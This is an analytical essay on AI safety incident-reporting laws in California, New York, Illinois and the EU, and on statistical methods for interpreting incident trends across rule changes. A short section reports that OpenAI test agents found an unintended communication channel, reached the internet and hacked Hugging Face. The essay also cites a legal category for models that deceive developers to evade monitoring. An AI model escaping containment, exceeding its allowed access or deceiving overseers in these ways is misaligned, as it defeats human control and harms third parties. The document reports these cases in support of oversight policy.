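- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
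- A loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

The duty applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that amount. Its AI Act also defines "serious incident" more broadly, to include serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

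| Law | Reportable event | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual report, from January 2028 |
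| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised annual report, from January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Serious incident | Model providers | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
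| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incident | Mainly providers | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive events | National authorities | No duty to publish |

All three states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states exempt individual incident reports from public records laws.

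California accepts reports from developers and the public through a confidential portal. Cal OES's official guidance page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no totals, and the state does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026. On November 10, New York opened its portal for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for high-risk systems in September 2025.

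### The first annual reports

A state's count of reported incidents starts from zero when its law takes effect, however many incidents happened before. California's report for 2026 will have no earlier year to compare with, so calling its count a record would not show that incidents had increased.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, but the first annual report is not due until January 2029. If ten incidents occur every year and the state waits until the deadline, the first report will cover 20 incidents and the second only 10. A reader who took both as annual figures would think incidents had halved.

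The state reports will also count incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous report, rather than incidents that happened in a given year. A backlog would move incidents from one report to the next. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could also depend on staffing, as the number of fully coded aviation reports probably did at NASA.

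European data on incidents involving high-risk AI systems will expand in stages. The duty to report begins in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and extends in August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Coverage will therefore keep widening for years as companies update or replace older systems, even if the law stays the same.

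### One incident, several filings

The state laws apply to any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models and don't require that it happen in the state, so an accident in Texas could appear in the totals for California, New York and Illinois. If ten such incidents occurred in each of 2026 and 2027, California would receive ten reports in 2026, and the three states together would receive 30 in 2027. Counting Illinois's two recipients separately would bring the 2027 total to 40.

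Adding the states' figures would therefore overstate the number of incidents. Using the largest state's figure would avoid this, but could miss incidents reported only in other states. Because the published reports are anonymised, outsiders may not be able to match incidents across states themselves.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If the states also gave each incident a shared number, officials could publish a combined total without revealing which companies were involved.

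A future federal rule could instead remove reports from a state's data. California may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require them to report to California. New York has a similar option but requires copies of the federal reports, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. If every developer switched to a federal standard, California's count could fall to zero while New York's continued as before.

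### Penalties and borderline cases

A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a fine of up to $1 million in California. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies may therefore report doubtful cases to avoid a fine. New York and Illinois also start the reporting period when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so some reports will probably concern events that turn out not to qualify.

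Companies also have reasons not to report. A report can prompt an investigation, and officials may pass it to other parts of government. Companies are asked on the form to explain why an event qualifies, which gives their lawyers a chance to conclude that it doesn't. In California and New York, the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers are required to report but have less incentive to do so. I expect over-reporting to matter most for suspected deception by models, where the definition depends on judgement, and much less for deaths.

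### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Narayan, most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

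California's law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this omission a mistake. Three of the law's four criteria require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth requires deception of the developer and excludes tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies. Even if it doesn't, the incident would meet the fourth criterion only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk.

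The incident can therefore appear in a database built from news reports but not in California's official count. Everyday harms such as voice-cloning scams, false legal citations and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors would rarely qualify, so probably few of the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 met California's definition. California's first report could list no incidents even if AI had caused a large amount of harm.

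Such small numbers also make trends unreliable. If a state averaged two qualifying incidents a year, chance alone would produce none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. A jump from zero to four would look dramatic but could happen with no change in risk.

The EU's reporting duties cover more kinds of harm, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that its definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. They also point out that reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Public databases may therefore gain little from the new laws. They could even lose cases if companies treat a confidential report as a substitute for a public statement, though there is no evidence of this yet.

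### What happened with data breaches

MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares Illinois's reporting duty to data-breach notification laws, which require organisations to disclose when personal information has been exposed. California's law, the first in the US, took effect in July 2003, and by 2018 every state had one.

Recorded breaches rose quickly as these laws spread. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, counted 157 in 2005 and 656 in 2008. Security may have worsened, but more organisations also had to disclose their breaches, and journalists paid more attention after a large breach at the data broker ChoicePoint in 2005.

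The first-year problem is clearer in a federal list of health data breaches. Since September 2009, health organisations have had to tell the US health department about breaches affecting at least 500 people, and the department publishes them. The list has fewer than 20 breaches for the rest of 2009 and about 200 for 2010. The 2009 count covers only a few months, and organisations had up to 60 days to report. The state AI laws have shorter deadlines, so this delay should distort their first year less.

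Britain's experience supports the concern about over-reporting. Its data protection regulator received 3,311 breach reports in the year to March 2018 and 13,840 the following year, when the EU's privacy law made reporting compulsory for many more organisations. In September 2018 the regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to its staff, that they did not need to report. An AI regulator could filter out borderline cases in the same way, but its count would then depend partly on the advice its staff gave.

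In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest analysed 2,253 publicly reported US breaches from the decade beginning in 2005, using statistical models that could separate a trend from random variation. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches.

The sizes of data breaches roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. One huge breach can therefore multiply the number of records exposed in a year, even if the chance of such a breach has not changed. Breaches also cluster in time more than independent random events would, so a month with many breaches is weak evidence of an upward trend.

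This finding does not prove that the danger stayed constant. The data began after California's law and included only breaches that became public, so they cannot be used to measure how much that law raised the count. More states adopted laws during the decade. If those laws increased the share of breaches that became public, a flat count would mean the true number was falling. The Identity Theft Resource Center's totals rose, but they are not directly comparable with this finding because Edwards and colleagues used a different collection and included only breaches with a known number of exposed records.

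AI incidents also differ greatly in how many people they affect, so if a regulator published only the total number of victims, the trend could depend mostly on the largest incidents. Separate incident counts for each level of severity would be easier to interpret.

### Keeping future trends readable

Keeping the definition stable would help most, but political pressure may make that difficult. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of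 California, 2026).

New York's regulator could change reporting practice more easily than California's. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts the New York regulator's broad power to make rules with the more limited powers of California's emergency office. Using that power could introduce more breaks in the incident data, but it could also let New York improve its forms without waiting for a new law.

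The OpenAI hack is a good argument for widening the definition, and a regulator should not keep a poor definition just to preserve a trend. The regulator could add a category for serious intrusions that injure nobody and keep counting the original four categories separately, so that the old series would remain comparable.

To do this, the regulator needs to know which criterion each incident met. The states' forms already ask why an incident qualifies, but written explanations are harder to count than checkboxes. With checkboxes, the annual report could show, for example, that four incidents involved suspected deception and one involved an injury, instead of only a total of five. Protecting anonymity may limit this detail when only a few companies report, though a regulator could combine several years of data.

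California's law also contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under most of its whistleblower protections, the theft of model weights counts if it causes property loss, but developers must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. The Attorney General will publish separate figures on whistleblower reports. Unless the definition behind each set of figures is recorded, a reader might take a gap between whistleblower and developer reports as evidence that companies are hiding incidents.

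Regulators also need a measure of exposure. Large developers must already send the states summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months, but the laws do not require them to report how much they use the models. For a loss of control inside a company, the number of hours that agents run there would be a more useful measure than the number of customers. Companies may regard such figures as trade secrets, so a regulator could publish only the growth in total use, which would reveal less and still help readers interpret a rise in incidents. It could at least publish the number of developers and models covered, since more models will cross the computing threshold over time.

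When a rule changes, companies should report under both versions for a period, perhaps a year, so that analysts can calculate a bridging ratio between the two counts. This would take little work while incidents are rare, but a ratio based on three or four incidents would be very imprecise. Officials could instead reclassify each old incident under the new rule if they had enough information about it.

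The current forms collect only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. These records are mainly meant to help explain why incidents happen, but they would also help officials judge whether an old incident meets a new definition. They would not recover events that nobody reported because they fell below the old threshold. California encourages voluntary reports of incidents involving less powerful models. Inviting reports of near misses in the same way could provide some of that missing history, as long as the state counted voluntary reports separately.

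## Methods for joining data across a reporting change

Analysts can often recover a trend across a rule change, but they need to supplement the published counts, for example with the original records, a second database or a survey. Every method relies on an assumption that analysts cannot fully test with the data, so a result is more convincing when two methods with different weaknesses agree.

### Recoding old reports under the new rule

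Suppose an agency receives 100 crash reports a month. It then narrows its reporting rule and receives 75 a month, which looks like a 25% fall. Analysts reread the old reports and find that only 60 of every 100 would have qualified under the new rule. The number of reports that meet the new rule has therefore risen from 60 to 75 a month, or by 25%.

| Hypothetical monthly reports | Before | After | Change |
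|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Under the new rule throughout | 60 | 75 | +25% |
| Under the old rule throughout (estimated) | 100 | 125 | +25% |

The bridging ratio is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, and the corrected growth is:

growth factor = new count ÷ (old count × bridging ratio) = 75 ÷ (100 × 0.6) = 1.25

The last row of the table divides 75 by 0.6, which is correct only if the crashes that companies no longer report still make up 40% of the total. If minor crashes had grown faster than the others and the old rule would now have produced 150 reports, the estimate of 125 would be too low. The rise from 60 to 75 would still be correct for the crashes that the new rule covers.

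Recoding old reports under a new rule works only if they contain the facts the new rule depends on. Before June 2025, the federal crash order had no dollar threshold, so companies had no reason to estimate the cost of minor damage. Recoding also fails when a rule becomes wider, unless the agency already has records of the newly covered events, as the FAA did for runway incursions. When recoding isn't possible, the agency has to run both rules side by side for a time.

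Companies may also apply the new rule differently from the analysts. If companies would have filed only 50 of the 60 reports that the analysts judged to qualify, the true growth would be 50%, not 25%.

Recoding only a sample of reports saves work but adds uncertainty. If analysts reread 50 reports chosen at random from several years of data and 30 qualified, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 46% to 74%. The corrected rise could then be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

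### Outcomes that every version covers

Analysts can avoid recoding by counting only events that companies had to report under every version of a rule:

growth factor = common outcomes after the change ÷ common outcomes before it

A count limited to events with a serious outcome is comparable across a reporting change only if the outcome is defined the same way and companies find and report the same share of such events as before. Even then, the count does not measure trends in the minor events it leaves out.

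For the federal crash order, the outcomes common to the old and new rules are a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, and a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Waymo (2025) used a similar approach for its safety comparisons. It stopped using a human benchmark for its rate of all crashes with damage or injury, because the new rule treats minor crashes differently depending on who hit whom and no data on human drivers follow the same rule. It kept its comparisons for air bag deployments, serious injuries and any reported injury, which it expected the new rule not to affect.

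That expectation seems sound for air bags but doubtful for minor injuries. Under NHTSA's damage threshold, a company may no longer have to report a crash in which a car taps a stationary robotaxi, causes $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck. Hospital trips are therefore a safer choice than injuries in general for joining the data.

The public files contain enough to make the comparison, though the form changed along with the rule:

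1. Combine the archive with the current files, keep the latest version of each report, and merge reports of the same crash, checking the shared incident numbers for errors.
2. Mark every crash in which an air bag deployed. The old form had separate entries for the automated vehicle and the other vehicle, while the new one has a single entry for any vehicle.
3. Mark every death and trip to hospital. The new form divides injuries into those with and without "hospitalization", which includes emergency treatment. The old injury entry made no such distinction, so analysts have to use the narrative or the deadline. From May 2023 to June 2025, a one-day report that involved no vulnerable road user should mean a death or a trip to hospital.
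4. Mark crashes in which a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Leave out older reports in which the person only influenced how someone drove, unless the crash had another common outcome.
5. Count each crash once, in the month it happened. Leave out June 2025, because NHTSA publishes only the month of each crash and the rule changed on the 16th. With files that end in mid-May 2026, the fairest comparison is July 2024 to April 2025 against July 2025 to April 2026, which covers the same seasons.

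If this gave 40 crashes before and 60 after, the growth factor would be 1.5. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/60)), or about 1.49, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.2, so even a 50% rise would be barely distinguishable from no change. To get the change in risk per mile, analysts would also have to divide the growth factor by the growth in mileage, which most companies do not publish.

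A publisher's own methods can also create a break. In October 2024, Waymo began reading its reports to identify injuries of unknown severity, where before it had relied on a single entry in the form. Waymo keeps earlier versions of its files online, so outsiders can check how much such changes affect the data.

### Separating a jump from a change of slope

An interrupted time series uses the months before a known change to predict what would have happened without it. A simple version is:

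log(expected count) = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The trend before the change is b, the size of the jump is c, and the change in the trend's slope is d. Adding the logarithm of miles driven to the right-hand side turns the model into one of crashes per mile.

In a hypothetical series, reports grow by 2% a month and reach 100 in the last month of the old rule. The model predicts 102 for the next month, but only 61 arrive, and growth then continues at 2% a month. The jump is therefore a fall of 40% (61 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.60), with no change of slope. Comparing the year before the change with the year after would show a fall of only 24%, because a year of growth hides part of the drop.

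The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. If a robotaxi company launched in a new city in the month of the rule change, the estimated effect of the rule would include part of the launch's effect. Rules can also take effect gradually. NHTSA issued the 2025 amendment on April 24, almost eight weeks before it came into force, so some companies may have adjusted early. Analysts can leave out those weeks, but then they have less data. If better crash detection arrived only with new cars, it would change the slope without producing a jump, and would look the same in the model as a real increase in crashes.

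Comparison with a second series that the rule did not affect can help separate the rule's effect from a real change in crashes. Suppose all ADS crash reports fell by 10% after June 2025, while crashes with outcomes reportable under both the old and new rules rose by 20%. Dividing 0.9 by 1.2 gives 0.75, which suggests that the rule removed about a quarter of the reports that would otherwise have been filed. The calculation assumes that minor and serious crashes would have grown at the same rate without the rule change.

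### Overlapping databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Analysts can do the same with two incident databases, a method known as capture-recapture. If the first holds n1 events, the second holds n2 and m events appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the 150 incidents in the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. Together, the databases contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are in neither.

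The formula assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases built from news stories break this assumption, because a newsworthy case tends to enter both. Suppose 100 of 500 incidents are newsworthy, and each database independently picks up 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Each database then has 120 incidents, and the two share 68, of which 64 are newsworthy. The formula gives 120 × 120 ÷ 68, or about 212, less than half the true total. The estimate is too low because both databases are more likely to include newsworthy cases, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap produces a lower estimate.

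An analyst who paired the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker would conclude that no incidents were missing, because the tracker copies its cases from the database.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one database covers mainly English sources and the other mainly Chinese ones, because few incidents will appear in both. It also happens if analysts fail to recognise that two records describe the same event. In the first example, missing 10 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 600.

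To compare periods before and after a reporting change, analysts would estimate N, the total number of incidents, separately for each period. If the two databases tend to include the same cases, and this tendency stays constant, it would distort the trend in N less than N itself. But a rule change may well alter the tendency. For example, if a regulator began to publish its reports, journalists might use them as a source, and the news-based database would overlap more with the official one.

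### Surveys and bounds

Researchers can avoid the reporting system altogether by surveying a random sample of people. They scale the answers up to the whole population and compare the total with the official count:

reporting fraction = reported events ÷ (population × survey rate)

Suppose that in a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen users of a system, 20 each describe one qualifying incident from the past year. Among a million users, that implies 10,000 incidents. If the database has 500 incidents for that year, the reporting fraction is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 9%. Repeating the survey after a rule change would show whether incidents or only reports had changed.

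As with NASA's survey of pilots, the result depends on matching definitions and on what respondents notice and remember. Surveys are also poor at measuring rare harms. If one user in a million has a serious incident, a survey of 2,000 users will almost certainly find none.

When analysts have no survey or second database, they can still work out limits. If they can place the reporting fraction between a lowest and a highest plausible value in each period, the growth in true events lies between these two figures:

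lowest growth = growth in count × lowest earlier fraction ÷ highest later fraction

highest growth = growth in count × highest earlier fraction ÷ lowest later fraction

Suppose reports rise by 50% and the reporting fraction could be anywhere from 20% to 40% in either period. The change in true events could then be anything from a 25% fall to a tripling. If analysts can justify assuming that the reporting fraction did not fall, the upper limit drops to a 50% rise.

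By the same arithmetic, better reporting could fully explain a 50% rise in reports only if the fraction of events reported also rose by 50%, for example from 20% to 30%. People who disagree about a trend can then argue about whether such a change is plausible. Bounds fail when analysts assume too narrow a range for this fraction, but a range wide enough to be safe often leaves it unclear whether events rose or fell.

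### Bird strikes on US aircraft

The FAA's records of aircraft hitting birds and other animals go back to 1990 and come mostly from voluntary reports. Reported strikes rose from 1,759 in 1990 to 7,516 in 2008. In *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, Dolbeer (2009) investigated how much of the rise came from better reporting.

Earlier studies had compared the FAA's database with strike records kept by individual airlines and airports, mostly in the 1990s, and found that about 20% of known strikes had been reported to the FAA. For 2004 to 2008, Dolbeer instead estimated the share from 27 passenger airports that had long-standing wildlife programmes overseen by a biologist, assuming that these airports reported every strike. They had 29.23 reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings, compared with 11.29 for passenger airports as a whole. If all the airports had the same true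 rate, 39% of strikes were reported (11.29 ÷ 29.23).

The assumption of equal rates is weak because airports with more birds may be more likely to hire biologists. Dolbeer's figures for damaging strikes, which are more likely to be reported, allow a rough check. The 27 airports had 1.77 damaging strikes per 100,000 movements, 3.6 times the 0.49 at other passenger airports in the same states. If the true rates for all strikes also differed by a factor of 3.6, about 92% of strikes were reported, not 39%. If the 27 airports missed some strikes themselves, the figure could instead be below 39%.

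A second database gives better evidence that reporting improved. Dolbeer took an engine manufacturer's records of birds sucked into engines and checked which of these events were also in the FAA's data. The FAA had 128 of 299 (43%) for 1990 to 1994 and 247 of 297 (83%) for 2004 to 2008. These percentages are probably higher than the reporting rate for all bird strikes, because a bird in an engine is hard to ignore and serious cases are likely to reach both databases. But Dolbeer used the same method for both periods, and the share almost doubled, as the general estimate did.

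The reported strike rate at passenger airports rose 3.2-fold between the same two periods. If reporting doubled, the true rate still rose by about 60%. A real increase is plausible because populations of many large birds were growing, but the estimate is rough because the 20% and 39% figures come from different methods. An update by Dolbeer, covered by Avionics Today (2015), put reporting at 42% for 2004 to 2008, instead of the earlier 39%, and at 47% for 2009 to 2013. The revision therefore accounts for more than a third of the apparent eight-point rise from 39% to 47%.

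Damaging strikes, by contrast, rose from 340 in 1990 to 762 in 2000, then fell to 512 in 2008. According to AINonline (2015), there were 605 in 2013, down 21% from the 2000 peak. That was 18% more than in 2008.

FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) extends the comparison:

| Reported strikes per 100,000 movements | 2000 | 2024 | Growth factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
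| Passenger airports, all strikes | 12.70 | 41.29 | 3.3 |
| Passenger airports, damaging strikes | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| General aviation airports, all strikes | 0.79 | 3.02 | 3.8 |
| General aviation airports, damaging strikes | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1.8 |

The FAA concludes that the aviation industry has become better at recording minor strikes. The average weight of the birds reported fell by 64%, from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg, which supports this conclusion because small birds seldom cause damage. Since January 2012, a new rule has also required air traffic controllers to report every bird strike they learn of, but their reporting system supplied 9% of the reports for 2024, which is too few to explain a threefold rise.

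The risk of flying at passenger airports may have changed even though the rate of damaging strikes there stayed flat. If reporting of damaging strikes also improved, the true rate fell. The trend also varied by height, with no increase in damaging strikes below 1,500 feet but a significant rise above it. The FAA credits wildlife control at airports for the stable rate near the ground. This is reasonable because populations of large birds grew, but the comparison does not rule out other causes.

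The 77% rise in the rate of damaging strikes at general aviation airports is harder to interpret. Dolbeer found that these airports had long reported far less than passenger airports, even when there was damage. Part of the rise could therefore come from better reporting of damaging strikes, which would violate the main assumption of the common-outcome method.

Dolbeer recommended keeping the system voluntary because it already produced enough data to follow national trends. Mandatory reporting would have given airports more complete data on their own problems, but it would also have interrupted a data series that began in 1990.

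### Surgical robot reports after 2012

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected problems with medical devices. The Japan Times (2013) reported that the agency had received 3,697 reports about Intuitive Surgical's robots by November 3, 2013, compared with 1,595 in all of 2012. An FDA official warned that the increase did not necessarily mean the risk had changed, because more surgeons were using the robots and recalls and news coverage had drawn attention to them.

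Intuitive Surgical (2013) gave another reason, which was that it had begun to report more malfunctions in September 2012. Most often these were broken cables in the instruments that the robot holds. Surgeons could replace the instruments quickly, and none of the additional malfunction reports involved a reportable injury or death.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) provide data for checking this account in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. They used software to extract 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, about 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors, and compared the number of reports with the number of operations. There were on average about 550 events per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. But injuries and deaths had stayed close to 83 per 100,000 since 2007 (95% confidence interval 74 to 93).

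The pattern fits a change in reporting. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after the middle of 2012, about when the company says it changed its practice, while reports of the most serious outcomes did not. But public concern about the robots grew in early 2013, too soon afterward for an interrupted time series to separate the two effects. Malfunctions that hurt nobody may also have become more common, and a stable injury rate could not rule that out.

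In 2013 the FDA received 938 reports of injuries and 58 of deaths, about 65% of all such reports in the 14 years of data. A company spokesperson quoted by CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, attributed the increase to newly received reports of events that could have happened at any time. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated their rates by the year of the event, so late reports counted towards earlier years. Using the year of receipt instead would have shown a surge in injuries in 2013. Even so, the injury rate for 2013 could still rise as more late reports arrive.

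The company also changed how it classified harm, moving some events from "other" to "serious injury", which would raise the number of serious injuries without adding any reports. Anyone who tracked only serious injuries to avoid the surge in malfunctions would have encountered a second break. Alemzadeh and colleagues partly addressed such problems by searching the text of the reports, and found 160 events in which a patient was hurt but the report had a different label. Searching the text does not help if the company's standard for what to report has changed.

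The number of operations is also uncertain. For 2004 to 2009, the researchers read it off graphs in the company's investor presentations, and where sources disagreed they used the highest figure. This makes the rates conservative, but it could distort the trend if the overestimate was larger in some years than in others.

Studies from individual hospitals provide a check that does not depend on reports to the FDA. They found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, compared with 0.46% in the FDA's data. If both used the same definition, only about 15% of malfunctions were reported to the agency, so a change in one company's reporting practice could have multiplied the count. However, the hospitals' figures ranged from 0.4% to 8%, so they probably did not all count the same things.

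## Whether incident counts show that AI risk is rising

Some people look at the rising incident totals and conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. Others divide the same totals by how much AI is used and conclude that it is becoming safer. Still others set small harms aside and point out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe.

People disagree partly because "rising AI risk" can mean that AI does more total harm each year, that each use is more likely to cause harm, or that future systems will be more dangerous than current ones. Total harm can rise while each use becomes safer, and neither trend shows what a more capable model might do next year.

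### Rising reports as evidence of danger

The argument that AI is becoming more dangerous has three premises:

1. The number of reported AI incidents is rising.
2. It is rising mainly because more harmful events occur, not because a larger share of them reaches the data.
3. If more harmful events occur, AI is becoming more dangerous.

Incident counts have risen. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose from 149 for 2023 to 362 for 2025, and the OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

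Some writers are quick to treat reports as a measure of events. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) begins its case for a US reporting policy by stating that AI incidents "have been occurring with growing frequency". The website Globaia charts incidents per year in a "curated sample", so the height of each bar depends partly on which cases the curators chose.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, present the AI Incident Database's totals under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". The total grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a nearly constant rate that adds more incidents each year. They interpret the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. But incidents would also grow by 55% if use grew by 55% and safety checks stayed equally good. Williams and Scurrell also give more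 direct evidence of weak checking, including a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. That figure covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that checking is falling further behind deployment.

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an analysis for TIME, Booth (2026) concludes that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer, but does not claim that each use of AI has become more dangerous. The article quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, who attributes part of the rise in incident counts to closer media scrutiny.

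Stanford HAI accurately describes a "consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents" across the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. But the agreement between the two adds little evidence that risk is rising, because both rely heavily on news and a surge in coverage would raise both counts. The OECD's count peaked in January 2026, during a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had prompted to produce sexualised images of real women and children. That one story may have generated many entries.

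The International AI Safety Report, whose advisers include nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, also does not conclude that incident counts show rising AI risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) chart the OECD's count of events involving AI-generated content and note a significant increase since 2021, although the OECD changed its method in November 2024. They warn that data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crimes are too limited to show how much AI increases risk overall. The summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), refers to "increasing evidence" of real-world harms. Readers could take this to mean that harm is increasing, but evidence of harm can increase even when harm does not.

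Such distinctions tend to disappear as a claim spreads. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes how the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale. Caveats can also mislead readers. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the database's yearly totals with a warning that the true number is probably higher. Constant underreporting would leave the percentage growth unchanged, so the warning does not imply that the true growth is steeper.

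The totals cannot show why reports have risen. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise to AI's broader presence in the real world, while Atherton points to media scrutiny and Williams and Scurrell to a lack of safety checks. Reports grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. If the number of harmful events had stayed the same, the fraction reported would also have had to grow by a factor of 2.4, which is possible only if it started below about 41%. It almost certainly started below that level, since the database is built from news stories.

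Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the rise in some types of incident. According to Booth, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfakes also became cheaper and more convincing over this period, which could plausibly have caused the rise. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, whereas a general growth in attention should have increased reports in every category. Total harm from AI-enabled fraud has therefore probably increased, although journalists may also have moved from older subjects to newer ones.

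Even these breakdowns can be inconsistent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the source of Booth's categories, lists false or misleading information among the types whose share of incidents has clearly risen each year since 2022. A category cannot shrink while its share of a growing total rises, so this statement and the reported decline must use different categories or different versions of the data.

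Repeated surveys would provide much better evidence of a rise in total harm than incident counts do. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That is about 350 respondents, nearly as many as the incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025. Asking the same questions every year would show whether that share was growing. Researchers would also need a suitable measure of use to show that each use had become more dangerous.

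In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant. Simon Mylius, who helped build MIT's tracker, told Booth to expect many more attacks that cause significant financial losses. A forecast like this needs evidence of what future systems can do, so it is more convincing when it is based on models' growing skill at hacking than on the trend in past incident counts.

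### Slower growth than use as evidence of safety

The opposite argument starts from the fact that use of AI has grown enormously:

1. Recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use.
2. The share of incidents that gets recorded has not fallen enough to explain this.
3. The kind of use being measured is the kind that can cause the harm.
4. The average incident has not become much more severe.

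If all four premises hold, harm per use is falling. Mengesha and colleagues reach this conclusion for chatbot conversations about self-harm, though they estimate that the number of harmful conversations has risen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reaches the same conclusion for generative AI as a whole.

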